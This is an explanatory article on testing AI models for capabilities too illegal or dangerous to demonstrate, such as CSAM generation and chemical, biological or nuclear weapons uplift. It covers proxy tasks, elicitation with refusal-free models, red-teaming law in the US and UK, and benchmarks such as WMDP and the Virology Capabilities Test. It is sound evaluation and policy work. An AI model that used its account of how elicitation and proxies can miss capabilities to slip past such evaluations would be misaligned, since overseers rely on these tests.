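# Testing AI for capabilities that are illegal or too dangerous to demonstrate

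## Why some AI capabilities cannot be tested directly

Companies that build large AI models, and the government institutes that check them, test new models for dangerous abilities before release. The results help determine whether a model is released and with which safeguards. Most abilities are simple to test. To learn whether a model can write working software, for example, an evaluator (someone who designs or runs such tests) asks it to write a program and then runs the program.

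A few AI capabilities cannot be tested directly. Generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, even as a safety test. Nobody may build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon to check whether a chatbot's advice was sound. Evaluators have to test a lawful, safer task instead, called a *proxy task*, and use the results to draw conclusions about the dangerous or illegal ability, called the *target capability*.

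### How an ordinary test works

In an ordinary capability test, the evaluator sets a task, tries to draw out the model's best performance, and scores the output. Completing the task is conclusive evidence that the model can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes as a lower bound on its capabilities. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the test setup may have held it back.

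*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, recommends adjusting the prompts, adding software that helps the model, and fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples). If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the score. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that weak elicitation leads to false negatives, in which evaluators wrongly conclude that a system cannot do something.

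Refusals can cause false negatives. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect that training rather than a lack of skill. Evaluators distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it will do when asked (its propensity). To measure capability, they often use a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training that the developer keeps for internal use. Barnett and Thiergart think that access to models without safety training could help justify a claim of adequate elicitation, at least where the public can only reach the finished model through a monitored service. Where anyone can download and retrain a model, refusals offer little protection, so capability matters more than propensity.

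A model can be capable of much more than ordinary sampling reveals. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, demonstrated this with a harmless subject. The researchers trained small image models on pictures of people with a certain hair colour and pictures of people in glasses, but never both together, and then counted how often the models produced the combination. With 1,000 pictures of glasses in the training set and ordinary sampling, about 1.5% of the images showed a blonde person in glasses. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers sampled in a way meant to bring out the combination, and the rate exceeded 25% with only 250 pictures of glasses. The different hair colours mean this isn't a strict comparison, but an evaluator who used only ordinary sampling would have badly underrated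 these models.

### When the output is the crime

A successful test of whether a model can generate CSAM would itself be an offence. US law forbids generating it intentionally, and of the groups Kale and colleagues consider (the public, AI developers, reporting hotlines and law enforcement), only law enforcement may do so. Hotlines may lawfully receive and store abuse images so that platforms can remove them and police can investigate, but they may not test a model by having it make new ones.

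The material itself also does harm. Offenders have trained models on existing abuse images to make new ones in the same victims' likeness, and each additional image is one more that investigators must sort through when they look for children in danger. People who have to view such material risk lasting trauma. The usual precaution for sensitive tests, running them in a secure facility and releasing nothing, therefore doesn't work here. Better elicitation doesn't help either, because using a helpful-only image model would only make the test more likely to end in a crime.

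Researchers cannot use a shared set of reference images because they are not allowed to possess one. According to Kale and colleagues, developers say they either test proxy concepts (lawful subjects that resemble the forbidden one in some relevant way) or avoid this kind of testing altogether.

### When the proof would be a weapon

One of Anthropic's danger thresholds for its Claude models is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A direct test would mean recruiting such people, giving them the model and seeing whether they succeeded. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists an attempt to develop a volatile substance as a simulation that may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical".

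Having an expert mark a model's written answer is a limited substitute for a direct test, partly because a good answer falls well short of a weapon. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) note that a competent plan is not necessarily enough to carry out an attack. The attacker would also need sophisticated equipment, time, and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

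The correct answers to a test may also be dangerous to hold. An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from true information getting into the wrong hands. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on completing critical parts of an attack, and on particular pathogens where the details are not widely known. A rigorous written test might need this information in its questions and marking key. The marker also has to know the right answers, but few people do in these fields, and governments may guard what those people know.

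Secrecy of this kind makes the tests hard for outsiders to check. When Pannu and colleagues surveyed twelve AI developers in March 2024, only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a detailed account of how they tested for biological risk, and neither had released its questions. As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave the sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. Their example of good disclosure is a test question with the pathogen's name and about a thousand words of the answer removed.

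CSAM and CBRN thus stand for two different obstacles. An *illegal test* is one that the law forbids as such, however carefully anyone runs it. A *hazardous test* may be perfectly lawful, but running it, or keeping the results, could do serious harm. Some tests are both, and building an actual weapon is the plain case. The difference matters because precautions can make a hazardous test acceptable. Vetted staff can work in a closed laboratory, swap the dangerous agent for a harmless one, or stop a step short. Kale and colleagues draw a similar contrast with government secrets, which a security clearance opens to the right people; no clearance level opens CSAM. Consent doesn't help either. A company can authorise evaluators to break into its own computers, which is why evaluators can test some hacking abilities almost directly, but nobody can give permission of that kind for CSAM. (The exact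 legal position, with its few exceptions, is a subject of its own.)

### Reasoning from a proxy

Suppose the restaurant owner now needs someone to run the whole place. The direct test would be to let an applicant run it for a year, but a wrong choice would do too much damage. So the owner sets a written exam on food safety, stock and wages, asks the applicant to cook one dish, and watches them work a trial shift.

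Any conclusion the owner draws from these has three parts: a score on the proxy (20 out of 50 in the exam), a claim about the target capability (this person cannot run a restaurant), and a premise that links them (for instance, that anybody able to run a restaurant would have scored at least 25). The score is on record. Most of the disagreement is about the premise, because nothing in the exam can establish it.

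A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out an argument that a model cannot turn an amateur into a capable hacker, treats the adequacy of the proxy tasks and pass marks as a separate claim that needs its own support. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend such premises, and stop development when the defence is inadequate. The degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score is called *validity*, and how much validity existing tests have is disputed.

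The premise linking a proxy test to the target capability can be either that a model that passes the test has the capability, or that a model with the capability will pass the test. A proxy that supports one of these premises may be useless for the other.

- A *rule-out test* relies on the premise that T implies P: any model with the target capability would pass. If the model fails, the capability is absent. If it passes, the question stays open.
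- A *rule-in test* relies on the converse, that P implies T: no model without the target capability would pass. A pass is then strong evidence that the capability is present.

In practice, both implications hold only with some probability. The owner's exam is a fair test for ruling people out but a very poor one for ruling them in, because many people who know the hygiene rules would still fail at running a restaurant. Doing well in a trial shift on a busy Saturday comes closer to ruling someone in.

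*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, follows the rule-out pattern. The developer picks proxy tasks that it believes correlate closely with the abilities needed for severe harm, and treats poor performance on them as evidence that the model lacks those abilities. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer uses a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems. Undergraduates in science and engineering score 60% on it. Before running the test, the developer declares that a score under 60% will count as strong evidence against expert-level ability, because choosing among listed answers is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory. A higher score will count as minor evidence for it and call for further tests.

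This reasoning fails if there is a route to the goal that evaluators didn't foresee. The applicant who fails the questions on wages may still run an excellent restaurant by hiring a bookkeeper. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that a proxy for a dangerous AI capability has to be something no one could cause the harm without, so evaluators need to know the possible routes to harm as well as attackers do. They think this may be achievable for misuse by people, though it takes a lot of expertise.

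Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. By January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute was warning that tasks simpler than the real misuse often had limited value for assessing chemical and biological risks, because leading models already matched human experts on them. A few months later Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than an earlier one on some proxy CBRN tasks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes a policy of applying stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, when a model reaches a danger threshold or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*).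 By 2026, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company was treating several of its models as able to give novices significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and had moved on to assessing whether a model could replace or speed up experts.

### The indirect routes

Evaluators can score a model in several ways without having it demonstrate the illegal or dangerous capability. *Written proxy tests* ask the model questions on subjects closely related to weapons work. *Partial-step probes* test only one stage of a longer process. Weak performance on an essential stage is a strong sign that the model would fail at the whole process.

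*Uplift studies* compare people who have a model with people who do not. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a ratio, U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI). A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. If people could not do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

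For image models, evaluators can use *proxy concepts*, as Kale and colleagues did with hair colour and glasses. They can also *inspect a model's internals*, looking for signs of the capability in its weights or partial computations without producing an image. *Direct testing by authorised bodies* is still possible in a few cases. Government agencies can study sensitive weapons risks in classified settings, and law enforcement can lawfully test a model for CSAM, though Kale and colleagues warn that it may lack the money or technical expertise.

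## The laws that bar direct tests and the exceptions to them

Laws on child sexual abuse material make it a crime to create or possess certain images, mostly regardless of the reason. Weapons law depends more on purpose, which leaves room for research. Nuclear law restricts the information itself, so only people with a security clearance can ask some of the test questions or grade the answers.

### US federal law on AI-generated images

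American courts let the government ban photographs of child abuse because nobody can make one without abusing a child. An image that a computer makes from nothing doesn't fit that reasoning. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, summarise the result: the Constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. (Three of the four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real adults that someone makes or shares without their consent.)

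Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which prohibits obscene synthetic depictions. The legal test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), under which a work is obscene if it meets all three of these conditions: an average person applying community standards would find that it appeals to prurient interest, it is patently offensive, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this judgment depends on context and cannot be made from an image alone.

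Federal law now bars possession of an AI-generated sexual image of a child if it shows an identifiable real child, if an ordinary viewer could not tell it from a picture of a real child, or if it is obscene. The second category is hard to reconcile with *Ashcroft*, and some images outside all three are legally protected. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, also holds that some of this material is protected speech and some, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls, is not. She expects online platforms to report all of it anyway, to a system that already receives more than 30 million reports a year.

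To stay within what the law still protects, a safety tester would have to know before generating an image that it would not look like a photograph, resemble any actual child or be obscene. Nobody could promise this, because developers build image models to produce photographic pictures and train them on pictures of real people. A tester who was prosecuted might argue that the output had scientific value and so was not obscene, but that argument would not protect images that look like photographs or resemble an actual child.

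The federal statutes on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have no exception for research or safety testing, however well-intentioned. The closest is a defence for somebody who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It could help a person who came across an image by accident, but it covers only possession, and a serious test would involve deliberately making many images. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, confirms that neither companies nor researchers have federal protection when they test whether a model can produce CSAM.

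Kale and colleagues set out who is legally allowed to do what, mainly from an American perspective. A hash in their table is a digital fingerprint of a known image, which lets a platform recognise a copy without anyone looking at it.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
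| May access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| May generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers cover detection. In certain cases, a company may be allowed to convert child sexual abuse material (CSAM) found on its own platform into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image) and train a detector on them. For anything more, it has to work through a hotline or the police. The exceptions do not allow a company to directly test whether its own image generator produces CSAM.

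These laws slow down even specialists. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a Thorn model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review the material. Thorn would do more red teaming (testing a system by acting as an attacker would) if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. In 2024, several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to a set of principles from Thorn that includes red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few of them discuss how they do it, possibly because they fear legal consequences. An Anthropic spokesperson said only that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material and continue to assess what the models can do.

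### Arkansas, and proposals for a federal safe harbour

Arkansas has a narrow exemption for safety testing, although Mai and colleagues list no federal or state testing exemption in the United States. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) extended the state's CSAM offences to computer-generated images that an ordinary person would take for a real child, and exempted some safety testing. The governor signed it on 22 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse* (2025).

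The exemption applies to material generated during "adversarial testing", which the bill defines as red teaming or a similar exercise in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. The tester must act in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk that AI systems will generate such material. Anyone who tests for personal or exploitative purposes loses the protection. The exemption is also limited to an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law for businesses such as online platforms. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can reasonably argue that it is one. A university researcher who downloads a model and tests it alone has no such argument, and would also fail the requirement to collaborate with the developer.

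The larger problem is that a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so a company in Arkansas could comply fully with the state's rules and still commit a federal crime. The Arkansas exemption is useful mainly as an example of how a legislature might describe the people and conduct it wants to protect.

Pfefferkorn, now a policy fellow at Stanford, has made the best-known case for a federal version. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a rule that shields people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. She told Mithani that testers now work under a handicap that people who abuse the models don't face. She also discussed weaker options. The Department of Justice could publish a "comfort letter" stating that it will not prosecute good-faith testers. It did something similar in 2022, when it decided not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal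 hacking statute. The president could also issue an executive order. Either would be quick, but a later administration could withdraw it, and testers would be relying on a promise not to prosecute conduct that was still a crime. Companies could also make separate private agreements with the department, but this would not scale.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that offenders might pose as safety staff to claim its protection. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to people whom a company employs or has under contract. That would probably exclude most impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers and let companies decide who examines their products. Kale and colleagues instead call for secure, limited testing by vetted institutions, which could include bodies with no commercial stake in the result. Pfefferkorn has also heard a political objection in Congress, that making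 red teaming safer for AI companies would amount to helping Big Tech, which many members would rather punish.

The argument became more urgent in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. In a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn wrote that current laws "don't adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution" and that this frightens companies away from testing. Her Stanford HAI profile, *Riana Pfefferkorn*, records that she called for immediate hearings. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's inaction is due to the law. A company can refuse sexual requests, filter its outputs and clean its training data without breaking any law, so legal risk is a poor excuse for weak safeguards, though a much better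 one for not knowing how well they work.

Two bills in Congress address related issues, but neither would create such a protection. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, deals with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*, it would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines in good faith and would fund research on detection. This would help developers search their training data for CSAM, but not test whether a finished model can generate it. The U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police.

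Some safe harbor proposals address a different obstacle, the terms of service of AI companies, which generally prohibit users from drawing out harmful outputs. An outside researcher who tests a model can lose their account or face a lawsuit, so *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to retaliate against good-faith research. The Federation of American Scientists has asked Congress to protect independent researchers by law. A company's promise would remove much of the danger to researchers who test for most risks, but not to those who test for CSAM, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

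### The United Kingdom: a ban on image-generators and a defence for testers

English law has no comparable category of protected material. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic AI images as "pseudo-photographs", and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers cartoons, drawings and other non-realistic images but sets a different threshold for what they must show. In the letter *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, conceded that the law either blocked companies from testing an AI's ability to produce CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

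Parliament dealt with this in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates a new offence and a route to an exemption. Under section 72, which covers England and Wales, it will be a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. As of late August 2026, section 72 was not yet in force; a minister has to set the date.

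Mai and colleagues read "made or adapted for use" as covering programs and services that somebody produced with the intention of creating CSAM, not those that are merely capable of it. On this reading, a general image model whose developer never meant it for abuse falls outside the offence, even if it could generate abuse images. The offence typically targets adaptors (or LoRAs), small add-on files that specialise an existing image model for some kind of content. Proving what an adaptor is for may be difficult when investigators find it on a computer without any accompanying prompts or pictures, and there are no earlier prosecutions to guide the courts.

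Section 72 also affects people who never generate an image. A researcher who obtains a suspicious adaptor to examine its internal numbers knowingly possesses something made for creating abuse images. The Act has defences for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for the intelligence agencies and the online-safety regulator Ofcom. An independent researcher might succeed with the crime-prevention defence, but would have to prove it in court. Some American states are moving in the same direction. Tennessee, for instance, makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed for creating CSAM.

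It is also unclear whether storing the model file is itself legal. Guidance in both countries treats data that someone can convert into an image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image. If that principle extended to the weights of a model trained on abuse images, storing the model could count as possessing CSAM. Mai and colleagues doubt that the analogy is straightforward, since a zip file encodes one particular image, while a model encodes patterns across its whole training set. In one experiment they cite, researchers recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images. However, little of this research has looked at adaptors, which often learn from a handful of pictures.

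The route to an exemption is section 111, the "technology testing defence", which came into force on 29 June 2026. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give a defence to people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. Until the regulations exist and a tester is authorised, the tester's legal position is the same as before.

An authorised person could carry out two kinds of test. One is to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as a tester might ask about a suspicious adaptor. The other is to check whether a technology can be used to create such material, as a developer might ask about its own general-purpose model. The defence can cover many offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing an image-generator under section 72, and possessing a manual on child abuse.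 An earlier draft covered only CSAM. The government widened it in November 2025 to include extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Hanson explained that it would also allow tests of whether an AI gives advice on grooming, so it could cover chatbots as well as image models.

The Act leaves almost everything else to the regulations, including who is eligible. When the government announced the measure, it had in mind AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for abuse images. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the Secretary of State set them case by case. They may also provide for fees and for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, and may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable with a fine. Ministers must consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department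 of Justice on matters within those governments' powers.

Section 111 leaves open several questions that a tester would need answered: how long they may keep an image, who may see it, whether a developer must tell a regulator about a bad result, and whether one authorisation can cover a contractor or a colleague in another country. The government said in 2025 that it would assemble a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the wellbeing of the staff involved. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues still described the defence as "yet to be implemented". Their employer, the AI Security Institute, has published a protocol with Thorn, but developers will still need the regulations because guidance from a government institute cannot make a criminal act lawful.

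Even a working defence would apply only to offences under UK law, so an American company that tested its model in California with a British authorisation would still be breaking American law. A large developer would presumably have to run the tests and keep the results in Britain, with staff and computers there. Mai and colleagues add that an exemption would not solve some problems, such as how to protect researchers from what they see and how to publish a weakness without telling offenders about it. It would, however, let authorised organisations check whether tests on lawful proxies predict the results of direct tests.

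Section 111 also permits developers to test but does not require them to. The NSPCC, a large British child-protection charity, welcomed the proposal in November 2025 but argued that the government should make testing mandatory for AI developers. Developers do have an incentive not to test. Testing means paying for the work, exposing staff to abuse images and dealing with whatever is found, whereas a developer that never tests can honestly say that it knows of no problem. But a duty on every developer would mean many more people generating abuse images, some of them in firms with little experience of handling such material. Mai and colleagues regard each new image as a fresh victimisation, so in their view every additional test that produces an image does harm. One way to address both concerns would be to make testing compulsory but have a few specialist bodies carry it out.

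### Weapons conventions and controls on pathogens

A scientist's purpose can determine whether work related to chemical or biological weapons is lawful research or a serious crime. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. They also promise not to develop equipment for delivering them in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is similar, and permits small amounts of even the most tightly controlled chemicals for medical, research and protective work.

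Treaties bind governments, so both conventions require their members to apply the same prohibitions to people under their jurisdiction. Britain did this with the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. In the United States, it is a federal crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and a lesser crime to possess one of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose. A laboratory may therefore study a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but no similar exception allows a company to make a child sexual abuse image to build a better filter.

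Still, an evaluator could not build a working weapon and defend it as a safety test. People have long disputed how close to that a defensive project may come. In September 2001, the New York Times reported on two secret projects by US agencies. In the first, which was in effect a proxy test, they assembled a small germ-production plant from equipment on the open market to see whether terrorists could do so. In the second, they built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. They used harmless substitutes for the germs. The officials involved considered the work defensive, while critics argued that building the bomblet broke the treaty.

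Separate rules govern the possession of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In the United States, laboratories that hold those listed as "select agents" must register with the federal government, and each person with access must first pass an FBI security assessment. British laboratories that hold listed pathogens must notify the Home Office and meet its security requirements. These rules prevent the most realistic experiment on AI and biological weapons, in which untrained volunteers would try to produce a dangerous agent with a chatbot's help. An uplift study in a laboratory has to use harmless organisms or general techniques instead.

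Written tests face far fewer legal limits. In general, it is not a crime to ask a model about a nerve agent and have an expert score the reply. American law punishes teaching people to make a weapon of mass destruction only when the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. Testers who keep such tests secret therefore usually do so because of the information hazard. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the law restricts the answer itself.

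### Nuclear secrets and cleared testers

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. In 1979 the government used this doctrine to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the higher courts never decided how far the doctrine reaches.

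This creates a problem for an AI developer, because a paragraph that a model writes about weapon design may be Restricted Data if it is correct, even though no official has ever seen it. The developer's staff usually cannot tell whether it is correct, and someone who can tell may not be allowed to say. A company without access to classified information therefore cannot write a proper marking key for a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, let alone publish one.

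Anthropic let the government do the testing. In 2024 the company began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff with the necessary clearances tested Claude models in a classified environment, beginning with Claude 3 Sonnet. They knew the right answers and could question the model freely without revealing secrets.

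Secrecy also limits what developers learn from these tests. Anthropic said in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it does not run its own nuclear and radiological tests or publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, so even Anthropic learns little about which questions its model answered well and has to rely largely on the NNSA's overall judgment.

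The partnership produced one set of public results. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it had cleared for use outside classified systems. Anthropic used the list to generate several hundred artificial prompts and tested the classifier on them. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

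That is a good result on artificial prompts, but it measures how often the filter detects questions about nuclear weapons, not how well Claude would answer one that the filter missed. Outsiders have not seen the questions, scores or pass mark for the NNSA's tests of that capability, and they cannot judge how good the elicitation was. If a later model did much better than its predecessors on those tests, the public might learn of it only through a change in Anthropic's safeguards.

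Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a published list of the nuclear questions that a model gets right would help a weapons programme. But the NNSA could disclose more without revealing any physics. It could state which version of a model it tested, whether that version still had its refusal training, how long the testers worked, and whether they judged the result to be above or below a threshold set in advance. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent body see the confidential details and publish a statement about them. This would suit nuclear tests well, because the NNSA already has the details and has no product to sell.

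## Written tests of knowledge close to weapons work

A thorough set of questions about biological or chemical weapons, with correct answers, would be an information hazard, so test writers ask about related but less dangerous knowledge. Anyone able to make a weapon from a virus would also know a lot of ordinary virology, such as how to keep cells alive in a dish and what to do when a routine measurement looks wrong. A model that does badly on the ordinary material probably can't help much with the weapons work.

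Developers rely heavily on written tests because a computer can mark them and the scores are easy to compare. In June 2025 Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biological risk tests that developers had reported for their most recent models. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

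### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark

In early 2024 most tests of dangerous knowledge were private, so outside researchers could not run them or build on them. In response, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions that anyone could download. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark had 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Despite its name, it had none on nuclear or radiological weapons. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. Later researchers have used a smaller version. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous knowledge, reports that this version has 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions.

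Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might get from a first idea to a finished attack, and asked what such a person would need to know. They left out the most hazardous knowledge and wrote questions about knowledge related to it in one of three ways:

- A *precursor* is something a person would have to understand before starting the hazardous work.
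- A *neighbour* is a less sensitive question from the same subject. Some topics in chemistry contain both harmless and very dangerous questions, and the authors chose ones near the boundary.
- A *component* is one part of something that is dangerous as a whole. A cyberweapon has several parts, for example, and a question can deal with just one.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question, and the authors dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists judged each biology and chemistry question, because most of the worries were about those subjects, and outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. This caution left gaps in the test. For instance, the authors deliberately added nothing on how an attacker might release a pandemic virus beyond what the questions on historical attacks already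 covered, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of what a model knows about that stage.

Li and colleagues used some of the discarded questions to check their proxy. They kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private set and gave them to two small open models. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because the experiment compared two sets of written questions and didn't test whether a model that answers either set well can help anyone with practical weapons work.

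OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 81.6% on biology and 59.7% on chemistry. Their tables include a random-guessing baseline but no human one, which later researchers supplied for the biology questions. Two years later, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave 86.4% as the best biology score among the models it compared, less than five points above the score of GPT-4, which was by then long out of date.

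### LAB-Bench and its successor

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, published LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how useful AI could be to working biologists. It has about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on everyday research tasks, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, searching a database or planning how to copy a piece of DNA. FutureHouse didn't design it to measure danger, but AI developers adopted parts of it for risk testing because someone working on a biological weapon would need many of the same skills.

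ProtocolQA, one of the most widely used parts of LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can correct a mistake in laboratory instructions. Each question describes a disappointing result, and the model has to choose the change that would fix it. Meta's version had 82 questions. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that such questions were very difficult for models in 2024. Models have since come close to full marks on some parts of LAB-Bench and outscored people on others, including the DNA-copying scenarios, although *LABBench2* repeats the original paper's warning about how much that human comparison is worth.

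Laurent and colleagues, several of whom made the original, have replaced it with a harder test of 1,912 tasks. Contractors with a PhD in biology or a related subject, or studying for one, wrote most of the questions on literature and laboratory protocols. In-house biologists wrote templates for the questions on DNA sequences, and the team expanded these templates automatically. Most of the new tasks are not multiple choice. In the hardest version of the new test, the model has to find the right paper and then the right figure in it, rather than being shown a picture of the figure as it was in the old test.

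The same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new tasks than on the corresponding old ones. They knew just as much biology, so some of their success on the original test must have come from its convenient format. This matters for risk testing because a person whose experiment has failed isn't given four possible answers that include the right one. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the new test is still far from real research. It involves no physical laboratory work and no project that changes direction over several weeks.

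### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety to measure how much tacit knowledge a model can supply. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover methods that could be misused and closely related methods, but SecureBio left out a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

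According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, averaging almost six years of research experience, submitted more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

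In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, and with ten statements it almost never does. The rule also lowers the scores of people who know the subject. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question right about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), if the judgments are independent.

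This helps to explain why virologists averaged just 22.1%, even with internet access and questions limited to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists when compared on the same questions. The first model to beat the median virologist had come out in February 2024, more than a year before the results appeared.

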